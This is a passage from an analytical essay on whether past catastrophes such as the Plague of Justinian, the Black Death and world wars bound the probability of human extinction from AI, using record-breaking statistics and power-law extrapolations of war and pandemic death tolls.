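Peter Sarris, a historian at Cambridge, replied that they had misread the texts and played down the genetic findings. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of his evidence, Justinian issued a law in March 542 to support the banks and wrote of the "encircling presence of death". Two years later he tried to cap wages and prices, because workers were taking advantage of a labour shortage. His government also issued gold coins lighter than the standard, the first such reduction since the fourth century. Geneticists have found the plague bacterium in skeletons from Edix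 Hill, a rural site in England, which suggests that the disease wasn't confined to large cities.

Newer finds from Jerash, in modern Jordan, also show that the plague could overwhelm a city. The Analytical Scientist's *Plague DNA Found in 1,500-Year-Old Mass Grave* reports that archaeologists found more than 200 bodies in an abandoned hippodrome, and that tests on several skeletons identified plague in five people. The geneticist Rays Jiang told Michigan Public (2026) that the grave filled within days. But one grave can't show what share of an empire died, and Michigan Public dates the outbreak to the mid-seventh century, about a hundred years after the wave Steinhardt counts.

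Sarris makes a good case that the plague caused a serious crisis, but that doesn't support the figure of 14.9%. Fabiano puts the population of Europe, North Africa and the Middle East in the year 500 at 54 million. If 39 million people died between 541 and 549, nearly all of them in those regions, the plague killed about 72% of everyone there. No maximalist in these sources claims a share that high. If the plague killed half of the Eastern Roman Empire's roughly 28 million people, that would be 14 million deaths, or 5.4% of humanity. To reach 10%, it would have had to kill roughly half of everyone in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East.

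Lower estimates are more plausible. On the advice of the historian Dionysios Stathakopoulos, Muehlhauser applied a 20% death rate for Constantinople to the whole empire, which gives 5.6 million deaths. He calculates that this was 2.7% of the world's population, but it would be 2.1% using Steinhardt's population figure. Ord's estimate is about 3%. These estimates either leave out deaths beyond the empire's borders or guess at them, but they also assume that the death rate was as high in villages as in the capital.

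### The An Lushan rebellion

The general An Lushan rebelled against China's Tang dynasty in 755. The highest death tolls for the war that followed come from subtracting one census from another. Officials registered about 53 million people in 755 and about 17 million in 764. If all 36 million missing people had died, the war would have killed 12.8% of humanity, a larger share than the Black Death killed on most careful estimates.

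The Tang census was mainly a tax register, though. During the war the government lost control of whole provinces, and people fled their homes or stopped reporting to officials. Many of the missing 36 million were therefore probably alive. Steinhardt's toll of 13 million implies that nearly two-thirds of them were, but nobody has an independent count to check this against. Muehlhauser's higher death fraction of 5.6% may reflect a smaller estimate of world population rather than more deaths, because 13 million is 5.6% of 232 million.

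Historians have the same difficulty with the Three Kingdoms wars of third-century China. Steinhardt wrote in his working notes that the wars may have killed 10% of humanity over 60 years, but he put a question mark beside the figure and left them out of his tables.

### The Second World War and the 1918 influenza

Population figures for the twentieth century are good, but death tolls are disputed. Wikipedia gave 65 to 85 million deaths for the Second World War when Muehlhauser checked it in 2017. He found that most of the historians' estimates collected by Matthew White, who compiles atrocity statistics, were below 55 million, with a median of 50 million, which would be 2.2% of humanity. A longer table in Steinhardt's notes gives 91 million, or 4.0%. Part of the problem is deciding which deaths to count as part of the war. The same table has a separate entry of 20 million deaths for the war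 between China and Japan from 1937 to 1945.

The range for the 1918 influenza is wider. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates from 17.4 million to 100 million deaths, or roughly 1% to 5% of humanity. The top figure comes from a 2002 paper by Johnson and Mueller, who added up published records from around the world, got 48.8 million, and suggested that the true toll might be as much as twice that. They had some reason to go higher, because records for large parts of the world were poor or missing and many counts left out indigenous people.

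Fabiano prefers the low end. He relies on a 2018 study by Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, who estimated about 17.5 million deaths and argued that anything above 25 million requires implausible assumptions, such as that censuses missed the resulting fall in population. Muehlhauser uses 60 million, or 3.3% of humanity, but admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If Spreeuwenberg and colleagues are right, the pandemic killed about 0.9% of humanity and would drop off Steinhardt's list of 17 events. None of the estimates is near 10%.

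### Famines, floods and earthquakes

The worst famines have killed between 1% and 2% of humanity. Europe's Great Famine of 1315–1317 killed 1.7% by Steinhardt's count, or 1.9% using the highest toll Fabiano found on Wikipedia. Most of the other large ones struck India or China. The Deccan famine of 1630–1632 killed 1.4%, famines in east-central China from 1907 to 1911 killed 1.3%, and the Bengal famine that began in 1769 killed 1.2%. China's famine of 1959–1961 killed more people than any of these, about 29 million, but the world had nearly three billion people by then, so that was just under 1%.

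Sudden natural disasters have killed far fewer. By the highest death tolls Fabiano found, the Chinese floods of 1931 killed 0.2% of humanity, the Shaanxi earthquake of 1556 killed 0.18%, and the Yellow River flood of 1887 killed 0.12%. He also gives 0.4% for an earthquake at Antioch in 526, but that would require about a million deaths, and the usual estimates are around 250,000.

Steinhardt explains the gap by arguing that an event can kill a large share of humanity only if it starts on a vast scale, as a climate shift does, or can spread. An earthquake can destroy a city, but it doesn't spread to others. Pathogens spread by copying themselves, and armies by coordinating.

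### How definitions change the ranking

Steinhardt's ten-year limit excludes several of the deadliest events in history. The next table shows the largest ones from his longer list, with their average annual death fractions.

| Event | Dates | Deaths | Death fraction | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongol invasions and conquests | 1206–1405 | 41 million | 9.3% | 0.05% |
| European colonisation of the Americas | 1492–1691 | 26 million | 5.2% | 0.03% |
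| Fall of the Ming dynasty and rise of the Qing | 1618–1683 | 25 million | 4.7% | 0.07% |
| Taiping war in China, with drought and famine | 1850–1873 | 60 million | 4.7% | 0.20% |
| Four famines in China | 1810–1849 | 45 million | 4.4% | 0.11% |
| Antonine Plague in the Roman Empire | 165–180 | 7 million | 3.0% | 0.20% |

These death tolls are at least as uncertain as those for the shorter events. For example, *Comparative SIR/SEIR modeling of the Antonine Plague in Rome* notes that scholars disagree widely about the death toll of the Antonine Plague because ancient writers left so few numbers.

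Muehlhauser allows events to last up to 30 years, which produces a different ranking. He estimates that the Black Death killed 9.7% of humanity, Genghis Khan's conquests (1206 to 1227) 9.5%, and the fall of China's Xin dynasty, between the years 9 and 24, 5.3%. Steinhardt's list is longer but omits the fall of the Xin, which shows that large events can be missing from a dataset.

Muehlhauser and Steinhardt estimate that the Mongols killed nearly the same share of humanity, but Muehlhauser assigns the deaths to 21 years and Steinhardt to 199. According to Steinhardt's notes, if the deaths were spread evenly over the 133 years in which most of the conquests took place, about 0.3% of humanity would have been killed in any five years. His guess for the actual worst five years is 1.5% to 2%.

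The order changes again when events are ranked by the average share of humanity killed per year. The Black Death still leads, at 3.9% a year using Steinhardt's toll or about 1.4% using Fabiano's. The 1918 influenza killed 1.1% a year, more than the An Lushan rebellion (0.6%) or the Second World War (0.5%), even though both wars have larger totals. Death rates in the worst years were higher than these averages.

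Long events create another difficulty, because many of the people who died in them were not alive when they started. For the first plague pandemic, Fabiano takes Wikipedia's toll of 30 to 50 million deaths between 541 and 750, divides it by the roughly 4.5 billion people born in the affected period, and gets 0.6% to 1%. Dividing by the world population in 541, as Steinhardt does, would give 11% to 19%. Neither result is the share of living people that the plague killed at any one time.

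Counting linked events together can double a death toll. Including the drought and famine that accompanied the Taiping war raises its toll from 28 million to 60 million, and the share of humanity killed from 2.2% to 4.7%. Muehlhauser considers combining the First World War and the 1918 influenza, since the war made the pandemic worse, and gets 4.1%. For the Plague of Justinian, *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* gives a 20% loss in the empire from 541 to 544, and estimates of 33–50% for the years up to 600, which include later waves. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* gives the pandemic as a whole 19% of the global population. The figure of 200 million deaths that people now attribute to the Black Death alone also came from combining events.

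The right time limit for a comparison with AI is unclear. A short limit fits the many AI catastrophe scenarios that are fast, and it excludes slow disasters, during which a population can replace its losses. The choice matters less for the sceptics' argument, because none of the slower events in the table above reached 10% either, than for forecasts of a 10% catastrophe, which count only deaths within five years. If the Black Death killed 10% of humanity at an even pace over seven years, it killed about 7% in any five of them and would not qualify.

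### Near-extinctions before history

Some writers claim that humanity came much closer to dying out in prehistory. If they are right, the largest share killed by a single event is well over 90%, rather than 10% or 27%.

The best-known case is the eruption of Toba, a supervolcano in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Steinhardt says it cut the human population by 97%, and his notes describe a drop from around 200,000 people to below 10,000 that lasted about 20,000 years. The idea of such a fall comes from genetics. People today are less genetically varied than they would be if the population had simply grown, so it was probably very small at some point.

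Fabiano explains the inference with an urn containing eight red balls and two blue ones. If you draw a ball at random, note its colour, put it back, and repeat until you have ten colours for the next generation, the chance that blue disappears is about one in ten. If the next generation has only five balls, the chance is almost one in three. A small population therefore loses genetic variants quickly, and geneticists can use the missing variety to estimate an "effective population size", roughly the number of people who passed on their genes.

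That number can fall without a mass death. Fabiano reports reductions of 40% to 90% for people outside Africa, but a small group of migrants leaving Africa would produce such a reduction even if nobody died early. He also says the decline took hundreds of generations. Yet his summary table lists the 40% to 90% as a share of the world killed and attributes it to a probable eruption.

Later evidence counts against Toba as the cause. In 2018 Chad Yost and colleagues examined plant remains and charcoal from the bed of Lake Malawi, in East Africa, and found little sign that the eruption had disrupted the vegetation there. Fabiano had doubts about their paper and still considered the Toba theory plausible. ÓhÉigeartaigh, writing two years after Fabiano, cited the same work and judged it unlikely that the eruption nearly wiped out humanity.

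Fabiano's other prehistoric candidate is a fall of 60% to 80% in the effective number of men, at some time after 10,000 BC. This decline is an even weaker guide to the number of deaths, because the effective number of men also falls sharply when a few men father most of the children, even if the rest live full lives. Fabiano notes that such unequal fatherhood may have contributed as much as warfare.

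In 2023, Wangjie Hu and colleagues made a more dramatic claim. Using the genomes of living people, they estimated that our ancestors' population fell by nearly 99% about 930,000 years ago, to about 1,280 breeding individuals, and stayed that small for more than 100,000 years. Other geneticists challenged this in 2024 and 2025. Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song concluded that the crash was probably a statistical artefact of the method, and Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula found the evidence for it insufficient.

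Even if the crash happened, it isn't comparable to the Black Death. It affected ancestors who lived long before *Homo sapiens*, and a population that stayed tiny for about 100,000 years is almost no evidence of how many individuals any one event killed. It would show that a small population can survive for a very long time, which is relevant to how many survivors a species needs. Neither this case nor Toba can be used to estimate the largest share killed by a single event.

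### Which events passed 10%?

Steinhardt's dataset lists two events, the Plague of Justinian and the An Lushan rebellion, as killing more than 10% of humanity. The plague almost certainly should not be counted, since to reach 10% it would have had to kill about half of everyone from Western Europe to the Middle East. The rebellion passes 10% only if everyone missing from the census had died. The Mongol conquests come close to 10%, but those deaths were spread over decades or longer.

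The remaining candidate, the Black Death, is borderline. With a world population of 450 million, it would have had to kill 45 million people to reach 10%. If 38.75% of 80 million Europeans died, Europe accounts for 31 million, and the other 14 million would have to come from the Middle East, North Africa and Asia. That is quite possible, but any figure for Asia would be a guess. If Benedictow is right about Europe, the Black Death passed 10% even without deaths elsewhere. If Europe lost only a quarter of its people and Asia almost nobody, it killed about 5% of humanity, and the An Lushan rebellion or the Mongol conquests may have killed a larger share.

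A fair range for the largest share killed by a single event is therefore about 5% to 17%, with 10% as a reasonable central guess. The upper end uses Muehlhauser's highest toll and his smaller world population. Dropping the 27% figure doesn't weaken the sceptic's comparison, because a lower maximum makes extinction look even further from anything on record. But it reduces the number of events that killed a tenth of humanity from two to one, or possibly none, which is very little data for estimating how often such events occur.

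None of the disasters on Muehlhauser's list had a lasting effect on world population, and even the Second World War shows up as only a small kink in the curve. But he estimates that no recorded event quickly killed more than 10% of humanity, and that none since the Industrial Revolution killed more than 5%, so nobody has seen how a modern economy copes with a larger loss. He would start to worry seriously about a lasting reversal of progress if about 15% of people were killed, a threshold he calls somewhat arbitrary.

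## How often does a catastrophe exceed the worst one before it?

Anyone in 1340 who took the deadliest event then known as the limit on how bad a catastrophe could be would have been wrong within about a decade, when the Black Death exceeded it. Critics say that people who treat the Black Death as the limit today are repeating the mistake. The strength of this objection depends on how often a catastrophe exceeds the worst one before it, and by how much. Probability theory can answer both questions, but only under strong assumptions.

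### The one-in-n rule

Suppose the share of humanity each catastrophe kills is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that ties never happen. The first catastrophe is automatically a record, meaning the largest so far. The second has a 1/2 chance of being a record. Each of the first three is equally likely to be the largest, so the third has a 1/3 chance. In general, the n-th has a 1/n chance, so the expected number of records among n catastrophes is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n.

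*Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (Glick, 1978) gives an accessible account of this standard result. The expected number of records has no upper limit, so every record falls eventually, but it grows very slowly, from 5.2 in 100 events to 7.5 in 1,000 and only 14.4 in a million. These figures hold for any continuous distribution. *Records in a changing world*, by the physicist Krug, explains that the shape of the distribution affects the sizes of the records but not their timing. This makes the rule useful for studying mass death, because nobody knows the shape of that distribution.

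Glick tested the rule on 65 years of rainfall in Vancouver. For each calendar month, he counted record highs and record lows, reading the years forwards and backwards, which gave him 48 sequences. They averaged 4.77 records, and the rule predicts 4.76. People he asked usually guessed a higher number.

### The 17 events in time order

The same test applies to Steinhardt's 17 fast events that each killed at least 1% of humanity. The table shows the first six, with his figure for the share of humanity each one killed.

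| Position | Event | Began | Death fraction | Chance of a record | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qin wars of unification | 230 BC | 1.0% | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Plague of Justinian | 541 | 14.9% | 1/2 | Yes |
| 3 | An Lushan rebellion | 755 | 4.6% | 1/3 | No |
| 4 | Great Famine in Europe | 1315 | 1.7% | 1/4 | No |
| 5 | Famine in China | 1333 | 1.3% | 1/5 | No |
| 6 | Black Death | 1346 | 27.2% | 1/6 | Yes |

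The other 11 events, from the Mexican smallpox epidemic of 1519–1520 to the Second World War, each killed between 1.1% and 3.1%. That makes three records, close to the expected 3.4. The match isn't strong evidence for the rule, because with so few events, anything from two to five records would have been unremarkable.

It is also unremarkable that no event has set a new record since the Black Death ended in 1353. If the 17 events are draws from the same distribution, the largest is equally likely to be in any position. The last 11 contain no new record only if the largest is among the first six, so the chance is 6/17, or about 35%. Nobody can infer from the lack of a new record alone that the world has become safer, or that the Black Death was close to some natural limit.

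Most of the doubts about the death tolls make little difference here. If the Plague of Justinian killed only 2% or 3% of humanity, the An Lushan rebellion becomes a fourth record. Lowering the Black Death's toll to 10% can matter more, because an earlier event may then exceed it. If Justinian's plague killed 2% or 3% and the rebellion killed 12.8%, as a literal reading of the Tang censuses implies, the last record is the third event, and the chance that no later event would set a record is 3/17, or 18%. If Justinian's plague killed 14.9%, the last record is the second event, and the chance is 2/17, or 12%. Steinhardt's wider list gives an answer similar to that of the original test. It has 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, 51 of which it dates to after 1500. The chance that none of those 51 would set a record is 34/85, or 40%.

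In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb examined 565 armed conflicts from the past two thousand years. They found that wars deadlier than any before them occurred about as often as they would if death tolls were independent draws from the same distribution. Wars that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps were very uneven. They therefore argue that sixty years without such a war is far too short to show that war has become less deadly.

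The worst war in their data also depends on the measure. The Second World War killed the most people, about 73 million, but the Three Kingdoms wars of third-century China killed the largest share of humanity, an estimated 19%, nearly twice Steinhardt's guess. The share of humanity killed is the better measure for this test because a growing population makes new records for the number of deaths more likely, even if wars become no more destructive in proportion.

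### How far past the old record?

The next event that kills at least 1% of humanity will be the eighteenth, so by the rule it has a 1/18 chance, or 5.6%, of exceeding the record of 27.2%. Such events have occurred about twice a century since 1500, which gives roughly a 10% chance of a new record in the next hundred years. At that rate, the chance would reach one half after another 17 events, or more than eight centuries. The average wait for a new record is infinite, because extremely long waits are likely enough to raise the average without limit.

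The size of the new record does depend on the distribution. Under a power law, the chance that an event exceeds x is (m/x)^a. If the old record is R, the chance that a new record is at least k times as large is

(m/kR)^a ÷ (m/R)^a = k^(−a)

Both m and R cancel, so the answer depends only on k and the tail index, a. Half of all new records are at least double the previous record if a is 1, but only a quarter are if a is 2.

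A catastrophe that killed everyone would be about 3.7 times as large as one that killed 27.2% of the population. The table shows the chance of such an increase, along with the same calculation for a Black Death that killed 10%, which is the better estimate.

| | Tail index 1 | Tail index 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A new record reaches 100%, if the old one is 27.2% | 27% | 7.4% |
| The next event reaches 100%, if the old record is 27.2% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
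| A new record reaches 100%, if the old one is 10% | 10% | 1% |
| The next event reaches 100%, if the old record is 10% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

These chances are per event of at least 1%, not per year. They are also very uncertain, even if every assumption holds. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a technical book by Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, shows that the chance of a new observation exceeding the largest so far depends on the number of observations, not on how heavy the tail is. With n observations, that chance averages about 1/n, but it may be far from the average in any one sample. For 17 events, the true chance of exceeding the record would be between 0.3% and 16% in nine out of ten such histories.

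The 1/18 figure also doesn't depend on how extreme the current record is. Li, Maycock and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood of record breaking heat controlled by current record margin*, identify this as one of the main influences on where heat records fall. A place that has just had a freak heatwave is less likely to break that record soon. The Black Death may have been a similar outlier. If the tail index were 2 for all events above 1%, only about one in 740 of them would exceed 27.2%, and one in 10,000 would reach 100%. The 0.4% in the table would then be about 40 times too high. With a tail index of 1, the correction only lowers 1.5% to 1%.

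### Why the curve misleads near 100%

A power law has no upper limit. With a tail index of 1, half of the events that reach 100% of the world's population would also reach 200%, or twice as many people as exist. If the index is 1 or lower, the average death toll is also infinite. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a curve with a limit and a curve without one can be practically indistinguishable over the sizes observed so far, then separate as they approach the limit. Fitting the observed events more carefully would therefore not show which curve is right.

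In the table, any catastrophe at or beyond 100% counts as extinction. This would be reasonable if a catastrophe with enough force to kill more people than exist would certainly kill everyone. But if the last survivors are much harder to reach than the first victims, as sceptics argue, extra force might only leave fewer survivors.

Cirillo and Taleb convert death tolls, which cannot exceed the world population, to a scale with no upper limit. When the smallest events counted are negligible, an event's size on this scale is −ln(1 − s) times the world population, where s is the share killed, so each further halving of the population adds the same amount. In multiples of the world population, the Black Death, which killed 27.2%, has a size of 0.32, and a loss of 99% has a size of 4.6. A fall to 5,000 survivors has a size of 14.3, which is 45 times that of the Black Death, although the share killed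 is only 3.7 times as large.

If a power law holds on this scale, the chance that the next event leaves 5,000 people or fewer is 0.12% with a tail index of 1, and 0.003% with a tail index of 2. The table's figures of 1.5% and 0.4%, which come from the same data, are about 12 and 150 times higher. Extinction itself is infinitely far away on this scale, so its probability is zero. Cirillo and Taleb chose the scale to estimate the average death toll of wars, and the zero results from that choice and is not evidence that extinction is impossible. Estimating the probability of extinction requires an assumption about how hard it is to kill the last survivors, and death tolls of 27% or less contain almost no information about that.

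### Planning for the last record

Taleb calls it the Lucretius problem when people treat the worst event they know of as the worst that can happen. It is named after the Roman poet who wrote, in Taleb's paraphrase, that a fool believes the tallest mountain in the world is the tallest one he has seen. Farnam Street's *The Lucretius Problem* quotes Taleb's main argument that each worst event, when it happened, exceeded the worst one known before it. Caplan, the economist who has bet against the end of the world, thinks this needs no theory of rare events. He reasons in a 2018 Econlib post that the worst event of all time either has already happened, and so equals the worst so far, or hasn't, and so exceeds it. The worst so far can therefore underestimate the worst of all time but never overestimate it.

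Engineers and planners regularly encounter disasters worse than any before them. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* argues that a flood will some day exceed the high-water mark of the 1910 flood in Paris, so the useful question is how much higher to build. Sketchplanations' *The Lucretius Problem* gives the example of testing a nuclear reactor against the biggest known tsunami, which was itself bigger than any known before it. Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025), in *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate*, think that record-breaking weather can do so much damage partly because planners rely mainly on past observations. They list several recent downpours that broke records by wide margins, including those in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands in July 2021 and in Pakistan in August 2022.

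Rainfall has a heavy tail, so the margins between successive records tend to grow over time, even in a stable climate. These margins tend to shrink when a quantity has an upper limit. The fraction of a population killed in a catastrophe may follow both patterns, with large jumps while the record is far below 100% and smaller ones as it gets closer.

Data on wars can be used to estimate how much people understate the average toll when they assume that no war can be worse than the worst on record. Among conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, with deaths scaled to today's population, the average toll was 17.7 million. When Cirillo and Taleb allowed for wars larger than any on record, the average roughly doubled, to 36.9 million.

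Taleb's Lucretius problem is an observation about how people plan, not an experimental result. People can also overestimate the risk of disaster. His book reproduces the abstract of a 2016 paper by William Goetzmann, Dasol Kim and Robert Shiller, who studied 26 years of surveys in which investors estimated the chance of a severe one-day stock market crash. Their estimates were much higher than the historical rate, especially after recent market falls or unrelated disasters. Taleb objects that the historical rate is itself too low because it is based on the worst past observations. But someone can overestimate how often familiar disasters happen and still fail to imagine one larger than any so far.

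### When the draws are not alike

The one-in-n rule suits rainfall because, as Glick remarks, people have done little to change the weather. In athletics, records fall far more often than the rule predicts because training and recruitment have improved. Mass death could follow either pattern, since weapons have become more powerful and diseases travel faster, but medicine and food supplies have improved.

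A steady increase in the scale of catastrophes would have a limited effect on the chance of a new record. Krug shows that if the scale of the n-th event grows in proportion to n^b, and sizes follow a power law with tail index a, the chance that this event sets a record becomes roughly (1 + ab)/n. If a and b are both 1, the chance for the eighteenth event doubles to about 11%. Faster change has a larger effect. For example, Fischer and colleagues report that all-time heat records on land were about four times as frequent in 2016–2024 as they would have been in a stable climate.

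The rate of catastrophes shows no clear trend. Steinhardt ran two statistical tests on the decades from 1500 to 1900, and neither found a significant change in the rate. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the frequency of large wars over the past 500 years. But there are so few large events that such tests would detect only big changes. They also can't pick up a cause of death that did not yet exist.

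Poor early records have a larger effect. Steinhardt's list has only six events in the nearly 1,600 years up to the Black Death, and 11 in the six centuries after it. At a constant rate of two per century, there would have been about 32 by 1353. If the missing events happened and were all smaller than the Black Death, the next event would be the forty-fourth, and its chance of setting a record would be 2.3% instead of 5.6%. Cirillo and Taleb doubt that historians have overlooked any war in Europe, Asia or Africa that killed a million or more, but their data contain no wars in the Americas before Europeans arrived. Old famines and epidemics may be easier to miss than wars.

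Errors in the known death tolls matter less for identifying which events were records. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb tested whether their conclusions held by making 10,000 copies of their pandemic data and changing each toll by up to 20% in either direction. Errors of that size would not change which of the 17 events were records. However, 20% is a mild test, because historians disagree about the tolls by much more than that.

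The events are not fully independent either. The First World War made the 1918 influenza worse, two of the Indian famines were six years apart, and two of the epidemics struck Mexico within thirty years. *Unsurprising surprises* (2018) found that after allowing for such links in American weather data, the number of records looked much less surprising. Counting each of those three pairs as one event leaves eight since the Black Death instead of 11, and raises the chance of no new record in that time from 35% to 43%.

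Finally, the list mixes famines, wars and epidemics, which may follow different distributions. None of the eight famines killed more than 1.7%, and both of the large records were epidemics. If we count only the five epidemics, the chance that the next epidemic exceeds the record of 27.2% is 1/6, or three times the earlier figure. But only 5 of the 17 events were epidemics, so the chance that the next catastrophe is an epidemic and sets a record is about 5/17 × 1/6, or 4.9%, which is close to the original 5.6%.

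### What becomes of the first premise

The sceptic's first premise, that no recorded event has killed more than a modest share of humanity, is still true. But it doesn't follow that no future event will, and the six centuries since the Black Death add little support for that conclusion. A sceptic who gives extinction a probability of zero because it would break the record is repeating Lucretius's mistake of assuming that the largest example seen so far is the largest possible.

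A more careful sceptic can accept all of this and still give a low probability. Records become rarer as events accumulate, and most new ones fall far short of killing everyone. With a tail index of 1, the median for the next record is double the old one, or 20% of humanity if the Black Death killed 10%. Every calculation above that uses all 17 events gives a chance of 1.5% or less that the next large catastrophe kills everyone.

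On these figures, even certainty that AI will cause the deadliest event in history would not justify a high probability of extinction. If the previous record is 10% of the world's population, the chance that a record-breaking event kills everyone is 10% with a tail index of 1 and 1% with a tail index of 2. Both figures would be lower if the last survivors were hard to reach. Critics who expect AI to kill everyone therefore need a reason, beyond the fact that records get broken, to think that its death toll would not follow the same distribution as those of plagues, famines and wars.

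## What probability of extinction does the record imply if it is extrapolated?

The chance that the next large catastrophe kills everyone becomes a forecast once we multiply it by how often large catastrophes happen. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* supplies both numbers. Steinhardt's 11 fast events since 1500 give a rate of 0.02 a year at the 1% level, falling roughly as 1/r, where r is the share killed, to 0.002 a year at 10%. He stops there, but nothing prevents us from extending his line to 100%:

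0.02 × (1% ÷ 100%) = 0.0002 a year

That is one extinction every 5,000 years. Over 75 years the chance is 1 − 0.9998^75, or about 1.5%, and over a century it is about 2%. People who have tried similar extrapolations disagree about whether the chance is roughly that size or billions of times smaller.

### How far to trust the straight line

On a 1/r line, a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave forecasts that implied a similar chance, 11%. They put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 9%, or 0.12% a year, which is a little over half of Steinhardt's rate. Multiplying 9% by 11% gives a 1% probability of extinction, compared with 1.5% from the line over the same 78 years. The agreement is partly coincidence, because over a third of the superforecasters' extinction risk came from AI, which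 is absent from Steinhardt's data.

Steinhardt's rate comes from 11 events since 1500, which fit the 1/r line poorly. The deadliest, the Second World War, killed 3.1% of the world's population. If frequency fell as 1/r, each event would have had about a one-in-three chance of killing more than that, and the chance that none did would be only 1.4%. The 1/r pattern therefore depends on older or slower events, above all the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, whose death tolls in his data are probably too high. A tail index of 2 fits the later events better, since it gives a 30% chance that none would exceed 3.1%. It also lowers the rate of extinction a hundredfold, to 0.000002 a year, or 0.02% a century.

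The line also fits poorly for smaller events. It predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but Steinhardt counted only 0.08. He suggests that many smaller events went unrecorded, or that the true curve is log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the death fractions follow a bell curve. A log-normal curve gets steeper as events get larger. In Steinhardt's figures, the rate falls by a factor of 4 between 0.1% and 1%, and by a factor of 10 between 1% and 10%. If it then fell by a factor of 25 between 10% and 100%, the extinction rate would be 0.00008 a year, or 0.8% a century.

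The rate of 0.02 a year may no longer hold. None of the 11 events began after the Second World War, but at the old rate a gap that long would occur by chance about 20% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the world has become safer. Steinhardt also wonders whether years are the right unit. World GDP has doubled about as many times since 1900 as it did in the nineteen centuries before, so if catastrophes kept pace with economic growth, they should be far more frequent now. He sees no sign of this in his data.

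### A 1% forecast for war

Wars are better documented than famines, and more people have fitted curves to the data on them. Stephen Clare, who writes about conflict between great powers, estimated a 0.95% chance that a war would cause human extinction between 2023 and 2099. Grilo replied to that estimate in a 2023 post, *Can a war cause human extinction?*

Clare started from Braumoeller's power law and its 3 in 10,000 chance of 8 billion combatant deaths in any one war. He doubled this to 6 in 10,000, because wars also kill civilians and extinction would therefore take fewer combatant deaths. Wars have begun about once every two years, which means 38 or 39 of them in 77 years. If war is as dangerous as ever, the chance that at least one ends in extinction is

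1 − (1 − 0.0006)^38.5 = 2.3%

Clare thought the absence of great power war since the 1950s probably reflects a lasting change. For that case he cut the expected number of wars by 80% and halved the chance that each one escalates to extinction, which gives a 0.23% probability of extinction. He put 65% on lasting change and 35% on constant danger, for a weighted average of 0.95%.

Almost everything in this calculation depends on the tail index. Going from twice the Second World War, or roughly 30 million combatant deaths, to 8 billion means multiplying the deaths by about 270, yet Braumoeller's probability falls only by a factor of 17, from 1 in 200 to 3 in 10,000. That implies a tail index of about 0.5, so wars ten times as large are only about three times as rare. Other published fits to war deaths have indices between roughly 0.35 and 0.75. (Many papers report an exponent that is higher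 by one, because they describe the density of the distribution instead of the chance of exceeding a size.)

Extrapolating this far makes the result very sensitive to small differences in the tail index. Roberts and Turcotte, and separately Newman, fitted power laws to the same list of wars since 1816 and got indices of about 0.4 and 0.8, respectively. A hundredfold increase in deaths makes a war about 6 times rarer under the first index and about 40 times rarer under the second.

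### Grilo's 111 curves

Grilo objected that Clare had relied on a single type of curve. For his 2023 post, he took yearly combatant deaths for 1816 to 2014 from the Correlates of War dataset and doubled them to allow for civilians. He kept the deadliest tenth of the years and used a program to fit 111 types of distribution to them. His estimate of the annual probability of extinction, 6.36 × 10^-14, is the median of the 100 best fits. It falls to 2 × 10^-15 if combatants are assumed to make up 90% of the dead instead of half, and rises to 9 × 10^-10 if they are assumed to make up 10%.

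The individual curves gave very different estimates. An ordinary power law gave 0.0122% a year, almost the same as the 0.0124% implied by Clare's estimate. A generalised Pareto distribution gave exactly zero. The far tail of this distribution follows a power law if its shape parameter is positive, but if the parameter is negative, there is a maximum that no event can exceed. In Grilo's fit the parameter was negative, and the maximum fell short of extinction. Grilo counted it in the distribution's favour that, in statistical theory, the far tails of most distributions approach a generalised Pareto. Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for two decades, told him that this result holds only in the limit of infinitely many wars, and that nobody can tell how close the existing data are to that limit.

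The usual measure of fit could not show which probability to accept, because 102 of the curves explained at least 99.7% of the variation in the data and their yearly probabilities of extinction ranged from zero to 15.7%. Clauset also warned that this measure is a poor guide for heavy-tailed data. He would first test which distributions are statistically plausible and then treat those as an ensemble. In 2009, Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman ran tests of this kind on war deaths and could not tell a power law from a log-normal.

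The method also relies on less data than it appears to. The worst tenth of the 199 years is about 20 years, and 12 of those fell during the two world wars.

*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) repeated the exercise with a longer dataset, the Conflict Catalog, which covers 1400 to 2000 and includes civilian deaths. Because the early records are very incomplete, Grilo scaled up the totals using an estimate of the gaps by the catalog's compiler, Peter Brecke, who called it little better than a wild guess. Grilo assumed that the catalog contains 4% of the true deaths in 1400, 10% in 1700, 22.5% in 1800 and 90% in 1900. Across the 111 types of curve, the median yearly probability of extinction was zero, the mean was 0.592%, and the 95th percentile was about 5%.

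The new data reversed the results for the power law and the generalised Pareto. The power law now gave a probability too small for the software to distinguish from zero, while the generalised Pareto, which had given zero in 2023, gave 0.035% a year, or 3.4% a century. Judging by the graph, Grilo thought the generalised Pareto fitted badly this time. But anyone who had preferred that curve on theoretical grounds in 2023 would have had to accept a fairly high risk in 2024.

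### What six centuries of survival rule out

A yearly extinction risk of 5.02% cannot be right. Grilo points out that, at that rate, humanity's chance of surviving the 601 years from 1400 to 2000 would have been (1 − 0.0502)^601, or about 1 in 28 trillion. The same check works on the other estimates.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Where it comes from | Chance of surviving 601 years | Risk over a century |
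|---|---|---|---|
| 5.02% | 95th percentile of Grilo's 2024 curves | 1 in 28 trillion | 99% |
| 0.592% | Mean of the same curves | 2.8% | 45% |
| 0.02% | Steinhardt's line, extended | 89% | 2% |
| 0.0124% | Clare's estimate for war | 93% | 1.2% |
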